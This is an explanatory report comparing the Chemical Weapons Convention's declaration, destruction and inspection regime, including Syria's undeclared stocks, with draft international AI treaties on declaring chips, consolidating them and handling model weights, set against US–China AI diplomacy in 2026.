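# Declaring and destroying AI chips and model weights under an international treaty

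## Chips, weights and the arms-control terms this subject uses

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties that would limit artificial intelligence (AI) using some of the methods that states already use for chemical and nuclear weapons. Governments would report the large collections of AI chips on their territory, move them to sites that inspectors can monitor, destroy or disable some of them, and give up any AI models that the treaty prohibits. Much of this approach comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which since 1997 has required its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. Supporters of the drafts think that very capable AI could endanger whole populations, or that rivalry over it could push great powers into conflict, and they do not expect governments to keep promises that nobody verifies.

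### Weights, chips and arithmetic

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary files. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. To answer a question, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines those with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough for a shirt pocket.

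Training sets the weights, which start out random. The computer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in a broadly similar way, rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights without changing them.

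Both activities come down to arithmetic, so they share a unit. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and running the model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token. Training the trillion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take

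6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

while an answer of a thousand tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁵. The training run costs as much arithmetic as 45 billion answers. (Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, which lowers both figures.)

AI chips are processors designed mainly for training and running AI models. Other chips are often measured against Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents, so a warehouse of mixed chips can be given a single total. The measure is rough, because chips with the same raw speed can differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with other chips, but a treaty needs some common unit. The MIRI draft, an agreement text published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research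 Institute's Technical Governance Team, applies to clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

In practice, a training run gets perhaps 40% of a chip's top speed. At that rate, the example above would occupy about 26,000 H100s for a hundred days. Holding the finished model in memory takes only about 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. A state therefore needs an industrial site drawing tens of megawatts to train such a model, but only four ordinary AI servers to run one it already has. Serving millions of users, or running the model as thousands of agents at once, would also take thousands of chips.

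### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Proposals for checking what states do with AI tend to start with the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, gives the reasons. Developers need computing power, and the amount used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Large clusters are physical and easy to notice. Governments can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can measure what a given set of chips can do. Production is also very concentrated, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

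Weights belong with the data and algorithms. Shredding a chip leaves one fewer in the world, and the owner can replace it only by going back to one of a handful of factories. An inspector who watches someone delete a file can confirm only that the file is gone from that disk, since other copies may exist. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy has no serial number or factory of origin. Much of the difficulty in extending arms control to AI models comes from this.

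The Board points out that smugglers can divert chips or tamper with them before anyone installs them in a secure site, and that developers can escape location-based controls by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A model's weights can't be run without chips, so a limit on chips also limits how widely anyone can use a hidden model. But it does little to prevent small-scale use, because 25 chips are enough to run one copy.

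### The vocabulary of arms control

A *declaration* is a state's formal statement to a treaty body of what controlled items it has and where they are. It should be both *correct* and *complete*. For example, a traveller's customs declaration of one watch worth €2,000 is incorrect if the watch is worth €5,000, and incomplete if there is a second watch in the suitcase. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, checks states' declarations for both. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for items in places nobody has listed, rather than go to a listed place and look.

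*Verification* means checking whether what a party has declared is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it more loosely, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party", and lists four methods for AI: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own use, and protection for employees who disclose violations. It thinks outsiders can already check, or will soon be able to check, things such as how much computing power a developer has, how the developer divides it between training and running models, and where the chips are. Current methods cannot establish what a model will do by looking inside it. The board's brief also lists kinds of facts that a verification system might cover, but the list does not include the deletion of a model.

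It is unclear how well any of this would work between hostile states. The Board found that the most optimistic experts expected checks built into the hardware itself to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought them impossible. The brief suggests beginning with less ambitious tools, such as self-reporting and cryptographic records. In one scheme it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. This notice is also a declaration, but it covers a planned activity, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft AI treaties also call for an inventory of what already exists.

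*Destruction* means putting an item permanently beyond use, so that getting it back would take as much effort as making a new one. Crushing a chip can meet this definition. Deleting a model's weights does not if someone has kept a copy, because the copy may still be usable and no institution can disable it.

*Conversion* changes a prohibited facility or material so that it serves a permitted use. In 2020 many distilleries switched from making spirits to making hand sanitiser, and they could switch back just as easily. Because conversion can be reversed, under a treaty it comes with continued inspection. Reversal is an acute problem for AI because the same chips can switch between training a prohibited model and running a permitted one within a week.

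*Breakout time* is how long a state that abandons the treaty would need to obtain the prohibited capability. It is also the time other states have to notice and respond. A state that had deleted the trillion-weight model described earlier, but still had 26,000 H100s, would need about a hundred days to retrain it, whereas a state that had secretly kept a copy would need only the time it takes to load the files. A secret copy therefore defeats most of the purpose of deletion, and how much the treaty loses depends on how many chips the state can still obtain.

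### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty in force requires states to declare or destroy AI chips or model weights. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that join it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or require states to declare chips or give up models. Only drafts by researchers and campaigners contain such requirements.

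A treaty of this kind would achieve little without the United States and China, which have only begun to talk about AI. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade negotiations in the United States, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the meeting the same day. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

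The published American and Chinese texts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", and the Chinese text keeps the term "AI". Both provide only for the channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

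Washington quickly set limits on the arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI but was also willing to keep talking to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

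Trump went further than Kratsios. On 29 September, four days after the announcement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal alongside a voluntary accord on AI concerns that the leaders of six large US technology companies had signed. By 8 November he had softened a little, telling CBS that the risks were manageable and that he did not oppose guardrails, according to Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026).

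Both sides had modest expectations for the November exchange. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, named three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and including more countries in the discussion. The reporting rules have some substance, since they would cover which events a government must report, how fast, and what happens if it fails to. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither list includes counting chips or checking what the other side does with them.

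Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific result a day later, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had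 explained how this would work by 28 November.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its November session. Xinhua and AsiaOne describe a conversation between the two presidents in Shenzhen, not a meeting of the Dialogue, and neither account mentions verification. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, still included a note that the session was due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

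Chips figured in the diplomacy around Shenzhen as goods to withhold. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia product, remained the best chip that China could buy under licence. Such export controls rely on the same physical facts that attract treaty drafters to chips, but one state can impose them alone, without revealing anything about its own stock. A declaration would require each government to tell its main rival how many chips it has and where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance to this disclosure because even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal other strategic secrets.

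## How the Chemical Weapons Convention makes states declare and destroy

Governments have accepted disclosure of this kind before. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has 30 days to submit its declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has 193 member states. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends out the inspectors. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the Secretariat, and the Conference, in which every member state has a vote, makes the most important decisions.

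### What a state has to put on paper

Under *Article III* of the Convention, a new member must declare the "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory" of its chemical weapons and submit a general plan for destroying them. It must also declare any chemical weapons that another state keeps on its territory, any laboratory or test site used mainly to develop such weapons, and the tear gases it holds for riot control. Finally, it must list every plant that has made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, including those it has demolished, and any weapons or production equipment it has sent abroad or received since that date.

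The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) specifies how detailed a declaration must be. For each storage site, the state gives the coordinates and a diagram showing the bunkers. For each chemical, it gives the scientific name and total weight. For each type of munition, it gives the calibre, the quantity and the weight of chemical in each. An entry might list 4,000 artillery shells of 155 mm, each holding 5.3 kilograms of mustard agent, for a total of 21.2 tonnes. An inspector can check this by counting the shells and opening a few.

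States must declare production plants separately, and Part V of the annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, requires the declaration to include the weight of each chemical the plant made and the dates when production began and ended. Inspectors can use these figures to draw up a material balance, which compares what a state produced, moved, used up and destroyed with what it has now. If a plant made 1,000 tonnes of an agent, and the state exported 100 and declares 850 in storage, 50 tonnes are unaccounted for. The method fails if the state has falsified its production records skilfully.

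The treaty allows some omissions, so even an honest declaration can be incomplete. A state may leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977, if they are still buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. It need not report transfers of one tonne or less of a chemical in a year, and for transfers before 1970 it may supply whatever information it still has.

Article IV requires a state that discovers more chemical weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy them. Without this rule, a government that made an honest mistake would have no lawful way to correct it. But the rule also lets a government that hid weapons admit to them one at a time, as inspectors find them.

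### From the bunker to the furnace

By the time a state submits its declaration, it must have secured its stores and stopped moving weapons out of them, except for destruction. Guards can stay, and technicians can do routine upkeep but may not replace a munition's chemical or casing. Inspectors arrive promptly and decide whether to count everything at the site, everything in certain buildings, or every item of a certain type. They put seals on the stores as they go, so that nobody can remove shells during the count without leaving a trace.

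Counting shells doesn't show what is in them, so inspectors select individual munitions for sampling and attach a tamper-evident tag to each. Technicians must take the samples as soon as is practical, and before destruction operations end. A state that had filled some of its shells with water and hidden the real agent elsewhere would not know which shells the inspectors would choose.

Until a store is empty, the Secretariat monitors it with instruments and inspects it with 48 hours' notice, at times the state cannot predict. Under the annex, the first inspection is meant to confirm that the declaration is accurate, and later ones to ensure that nothing leaves the store undetected. These checks cover only places the state has already declared.

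The annex defines destruction as converting the chemical in an "essentially irreversible" way into a form unsuitable for weapons, and making the munition permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own method, but may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. According to the OPCW, states burn the agent in a furnace or neutralise it with other chemicals. Empty munitions can be cut apart.

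Preparation takes most of a year. The Secretariat must send the state a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before a destruction plant starts up and visit the site at least 240 days before. The Executive Council should finish reviewing the plan 180 days before, and inspectors get access 60 days before to install and test their equipment. Once work begins, the state gives the inspectors four hours' written notice of each shipment, stating the types, the quantities and whether any tagged items are on board. The inspectors count the shipment again when it arrives. From then on they are continuously present and follow the process in person, on closed-circuit television and on the plant's own display screens. They can check the resulting chemical and the mutilated metal casings. Within 30 days of destroying everything, the state certifies that it has done so, and the Secretariat confirms it.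 The owner normally pays for both the destruction and the inspectors.

Production plants go through a similar sequence under Article V of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. All work except closing down must stop at once, and the plant must be shut within 90 days. Workers disconnect the equipment, bolt solid plates over the pipes so nothing can flow in or out, and cut the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. Inspectors come between day 90 and day 120 to check the inventory and fit temporary seals, and can return up to four times a year. The state must then destroy the equipment and the buildings, starting within a year of joining. In exceptional cases the Conference may let it convert the plant to civilian use instead.

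### The timetable, and why it slipped

The annex sorts weapons into categories. Category 1 consists mainly of weapons based on the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard, which have little or no peaceful use. Category 2 covers weapons based on other chemicals, and Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and equipment. States had five years to destroy Categories 2 and 3, in equal yearly instalments. Category 1 had a longer schedule:

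| Share of Category 1 weapons to be destroyed | Years after entry into force | Date for founding members |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 3 | April 2000 |
| At least 20% | 5 | April 2002 |
| At least 45% | 7 | April 2004 |
| All | 10 | April 2007 |
| All, with the longest permitted extension | 15 | April 2012 |

The slow start gave plant operators time to learn the work and governments time to build some trust. Setting the destruction targets as percentages also protected the smaller powers. If one state begins with 30,000 tonnes and another with 1,000, they may still have 16,500 and 550 tonnes after seven years, so the smaller state never has to disarm completely while its rival keeps most of its stock. The annex's term for this is "levelling out".

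For plants that make the most dangerous agents, destruction is measured by production capacity. The members set a common level for the end of the eighth year, and a state above it destroys the excess in two equal parts, the first by the end of year five and the second by the end of year eight. If a state had a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year and the agreed level were 1,000, it would destroy 2,000 tonnes of capacity in each of those two periods and the last 1,000 in years nine and ten.

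A state that fell behind could ask for more time. It had to apply by the end of the ninth year with a detailed plan, and the Conference could grant only the minimum extension necessary, with conditions. During the extension, the state had to report its progress every 90 days. The deadline could not move past the fifteenth year.

Destruction fell far behind this schedule. Eleven years after the Convention took effect, and a year after the original deadline for destroying everything, members had destroyed a little over a third of roughly 71,000 tonnes, according to OPCW data published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Libya, Russia and the United States all still had stocks when the final limit passed in April 2012. A few months earlier, the other members had agreed that the three should continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting, and nobody imposed a penalty. Russia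 finished destroying its stocks in 2017.

The United States took longest. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, described the work as a complicated technological challenge that lasted more than 30 years. Much of the difficulty was local, because Congress had barred the army from moving chemical munitions across state lines and each storage site therefore needed its own destruction plant. People living near the depots at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky objected to incinerators, and Congress ordered a search for alternatives. The plants that neutralised the agent there opened in the second half of the 2010s, after the treaty's last deadline. The Convention also made the work harder by ruling out the quickest and cheapest methods and requiring states to give safety and the environment the highest priority.

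The OPCW told the United Nations that by September 2019 the United States had destroyed 93.05% of its stock of the most dangerous agents and planned to finish by 2023. Dawn reported that about 127 tonnes remained in May 2023. The United States destroyed the last item, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, at Blue Grass on 7 July, according to the Pentagon statement carried by Israel National News. The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that all declared stockpiles were gone, more than eleven years after the last date the annex allowed. Despite this poor record on the deadline, verification worked rather well, because the other members knew throughout how much was left and where it was.

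### Why inspectors could be sure about the declared weapons

The final declared total was 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, 14 states had declared 97 production plants, of which they had destroyed 74 and converted 23, and inspectors had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by August 2025. India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC) adds that eight states declared the agent, 70,493 tonnes of it in Category 1.

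These totals deserve a good deal of confidence, largely because chemical agent can be weighed and munitions can be counted. The quantity that enters a destruction plant should match the quantity that left storage, and if it doesn't, the inspectors know how much is missing.

Destruction also happens in only a few places, because the annex restricts it to sites built or adapted for it. Inspectors could concentrate on those sites, and had months to study the pipework before the first shell arrived. The production plants were just as distinctive, and a state could not easily restart one after demolishing its specialised equipment.

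Destruction averaged about 2,800 tonnes a year worldwide over 26 years, which was slow enough for people to watch in person. It is permanent, and a laboratory can test for it because neutralised mustard is chemically different from mustard.

There was also a political reason. The American stockpile was obsolete, and the government mostly wanted to get rid of it, so it had little reason to cheat. AI chips are also countable and easy to destroy, but they are among the most valuable things a state could be asked to hand over, and they sit in commercial data centres that also handle ordinary computing. Model weights, unlike chips, are hard to count and destroy.

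None of this shows that the eight states had declared everything. The OPCW says only that all *declared* stockpiles have been destroyed. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Convention and have declared nothing under it. Among the members, Syria is the best-documented failure.

### Syria and the missing weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under about as much pressure to declare honestly as outsiders can put on a state. A sarin attack had hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, a few weeks earlier. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* reports that Russia and the United States were pressing President Bashar al-Assad's government to give up its chemical weapons, and that Washington and its allies were threatening airstrikes.

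The process worked well for the part of the programme that Syria declared. An international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of agent during a civil war, and the Secretariat verified on 6 January 2016 that everything Syria had declared was gone. It also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants on Syria's list (OPCW, 2025), which make up more than a quarter of all the plants that states have declared.

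In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The team held 27 rounds of consultations with the Syrian authorities, visited sites, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding things it had left out. The team raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria had not declared or could not account for.

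Meanwhile, the weapons were still being used. An OPCW fact-finding mission examined 76 allegations and identified 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use: 14 with chlorine, three with sulfur mustard and three with sarin. These incidents don't all count equally against the declaration, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that any country may possess until someone decides to use it as a weapon. Investigators also attributed some of the mustard attacks to Islamic State.

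Sarin has no such innocent explanation. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used it twice at Lataminah in March 2017, fourteen months after the Secretariat had confirmed that the declared stockpile was destroyed. Joint OPCW–UN investigators held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun a few days later. The government had either kept some sarin or made more, and either way it was hiding something the Convention required it to declare.

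The OPCW's 2025 paper concludes that Syria's former authorities "continually, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead the Secretariat". "Unsuccessfully" is partly fair, because the Secretariat never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. But inspectors could know the declaration was incomplete without knowing what was missing, and for a decade they could not find and destroy what Syria had hidden.

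The inspectors' situation changed when Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and in October 2025 the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in the country. Syria had named 26 locations in 2013, and the inspectors now suspected about 100 more, Associated Press (2026) reported. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they had visited 20 locations by March 2026 and collected about 6,000 documents on site. In January, the Syrians also handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Samples from one undeclared location contained indicators of nerve agents. All 19 issues were still open, and Syria had told the other members that it lacked the money and expertise to finish the job alone.

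The same statement shows how easily even a cooperative state can spoil evidence. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was unsafe, so both sides agreed to postpone a visit, and the Secretariat asked the Syrians to leave the cylinders where they were. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said they didn't know where they were. The next day, officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors saw parts there that may have come from the cylinders. All 75 may have been scrapped, but the inspectors had not counted them, sampled them or watched their destruction, so they could not confirm what the cylinders had held or how many had been destroyed. Syria opened an investigation.

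The largest finds came in May 2026. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that a team had discovered dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several "high-priority undeclared locations". Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). For almost thirteen years, then, the Convention's inspectors had missed weapons of the kind that had led Syria to join it.

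Syria has started destroying chemical weapons again, this time with inspectors watching. The Executive Council had already authorised faster, on-site destruction where necessary. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states in November (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). This was the first such work in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The first chemical missile from the old programme was destroyed next, also under OPCW verification, Shatta (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency on 26 November in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. In July the OPCW had cited a "significant change in circumstances" when it restored the voting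 rights it suspended in 2021 (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)).

The change of government made most of this possible. Former insiders talked, officials handed over files, and inspectors could go to places that Assad's government had never named. The Convention lets states request short-notice challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but no state has ever requested one. Libya had followed a similar course. It joined in 2004 and declared its weapons, but after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, a new government reported mustard agent and munitions that Gaddafi's had not declared.

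## What the draft AI treaties say about declaring and destroying

The main draft AI treaties would have a state declare its chips mainly so that it could keep using them, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state declares its weapons because it has agreed to destroy them. None of these AI drafts requires states to destroy all their working chips. One bans the possession of large models but doesn't specify how to get rid of them.

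### Four proposals

Andrea Miotti's short treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture and later led the campaign group ControlAI, borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

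*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a longer text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with methods like today's. The draft treaty acknowledges that its drafters are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are guesses. Its proposed International Superintelligence Agency would have the same three organs as the OPCW, but only 15 states would sit on its Executive Council.

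The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a later version of this text. It keeps most of the clauses on chips but replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. At first, those two states are the only members of the coalition's Executive Council. They act by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body. The Council must approve challenge inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues published the argument again in 2026, without the treaty text, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

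The most recent proposal is a scenario without treaty text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. AI development then continues under a limit that the two governments raise together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

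The proposals treat the six possible duties as follows:

| Duty | Miotti | Book version | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Report "large concentrations" of hardware; no minimum size or deadline | Register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days | Same | Find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records |
| Consolidate chips | No duty | Bring those clusters into declared, monitored sites within 120 days | Same | Move chips to audited "whitesites" |
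| Destroy or disable chips | No duty | In normal operation, only broken or surplus chips | Same, plus possible remote switch-off if nobody can verify compliance | No duty while the deal holds; each side could destroy the other's computing power |
| Close production | No duty | Halt only where monitoring is missing or not feasible | Same, plus a possible cap on annual output | No closure; factories supply licensed customers only |
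| Declare models | No inventory | No inventory; report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance | No inventory; same reports, plus written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | No inventory; auditors monitor what the data centres do |
| Delete weights | Possession banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; no procedure for disposal | No duty | No duty; existing models stay in use | No duty |

### How much comes from the Convention

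Scher and colleagues take the challenge inspections in their draft treaty from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also cite the Convention as a precedent for banning transfers to outsiders and for passing national laws that bind private companies. Its 97 declared production plants are their precedent for declared sites, but the parallel covers only the declaration. Both treaties confine an activity to places that inspectors know about. The Convention's members then demolished or converted the plants, whereas the owners of a declared data centre would keep operating it.

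The MIRI draft cites older agreements between rival powers as precedents for the inventory. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed warships and their tonnage, and under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

The closest model is the nuclear arrangement under which a state without nuclear weapons may run reactors as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that it uses them peacefully. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the MIRI draft's authors described access to nuclear power as compensation for the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The draft offers a similar bargain, in which members may own AI chips under supervision and agree not to sell any to countries that stay outside the treaty.

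This gives states a better reason to be honest than the Convention did. A government that declared sarin had to destroy it, whereas a declared chip can go on earning money and an undeclared cluster is illegal and has to be hidden. The drawback is that a state's rivals keep their chips too. The AI drafts don't reduce anyone's stock, so they have no equivalent of the Convention's percentage targets. If one country has five times as many chips as another when the treaty begins, the drafts don't require it to give up that lead.

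The Convention imposes a general duty to destroy on states when they join, whereas the closest equivalent in the book version applies when a state withdraws. A withdrawing member must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

The two related drafts also differ in their wording about destruction. According to the book version's notes on *Article V Chip Consolidation*, gathering chips in declared sites would make it easier for other states "to destroy these chips" if a member kept breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues repeat the sentence almost word for word, but with "disable" in place of "destroy".

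The articles themselves also changed in the same direction. The MIRI draft adds "remote deactivation capabilities" to the monitoring methods that inspectors may use, so that the Executive Council could turn off chips when nobody could verify what they were doing. The book version does not include this power, but it does allow states to respond to a serious violation, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure or military action against AI hardware.

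A remote switch would be less dangerous than an air strike, but the hardware isn't ready. Scher and colleagues, relying on estimates published in 2024, expect that chips with controls robust enough to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. The voting rule is also a problem. If the Council acts only by consensus, the United States and China would each have to agree to have their own chips disabled.

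### What happens to the models

Of the draft treaties, Miotti's comes closest to requiring states to give up weights. Article II obliges states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold, whether civilian or military. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it neither requires states to destroy what they already have nor explains how to do so.

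A company that owned such a model when the treaty took effect would still have to get rid of it, presumably by deleting it. The treaty also bans transfers, so the company could not lawfully give the weights to an international body for safekeeping unless a later agreement made an exception. The treaty does not provide anyone to check the deletion. It only commits states to negotiate in good faith to create an agency and a protocol for outside investigators. States must prepare emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but the one example Miotti gives is cutting off access to it over the internet, which would stop the public from using the model but leave the weights in place.

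Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which is one on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers of large models do most of their training arithmetic with 16 or fewer digits because it is faster. If read literally, the ban might therefore miss most of the computation it is meant to limit. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

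By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to possess any of them. The MIRI draft would let people keep using them all but would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP for any model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues allow continued use because many developers have published their models' weights, and "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them".

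This is a good reason to leave published weights alone, but it does not apply to models that companies keep on their own servers, where inspectors could at least find the copies a company declared. For those, the draft relies on a judgement, made in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

That judgement predates the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and needs revisiting each time models improve, as Scher and colleagues accept. If developers had already trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, or one that could automate much of AI research, they think governments would have to control running models as well as training them, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. The longer states wait to sign a treaty like this one, the harder it becomes to leave old models alone, and the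 more the treaty needs a clause on weights.

The draft also doesn't specify what should happen to weights produced by a violation. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report it and stop it, and the run may resume only with permission. By then, the unfinished model may already have had most of its training. During permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the Coalition Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. This is the main provision under which an inspector would handle weights, and it increases the number of copies.

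The limit on unmonitored chips also does little to stop someone from running a hidden model. Scher and colleagues set it with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes secret training on that scale impractical. Running a model depends much more on memory, and H100-equivalents measure only speed. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but holds 141 gigabytes instead of 80. Sixteen H200s hold about 2.26 terabytes, enough for the two-terabyte, trillion-weight model described earlier. They count as exactly 16 H100-equivalents, and the treaty covers only clusters above 16, so a state could keep a forbidden copy and run it for a small number of users on hardware it never had to declare.

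The book version's fifteen articles contain no order to delete weights, and neither do the MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and their use. Plan A relies on containment. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres where network connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and where guards search people for portable drives. In the scenario, developers also preserve old models out of concern for the welfare of AI systems.

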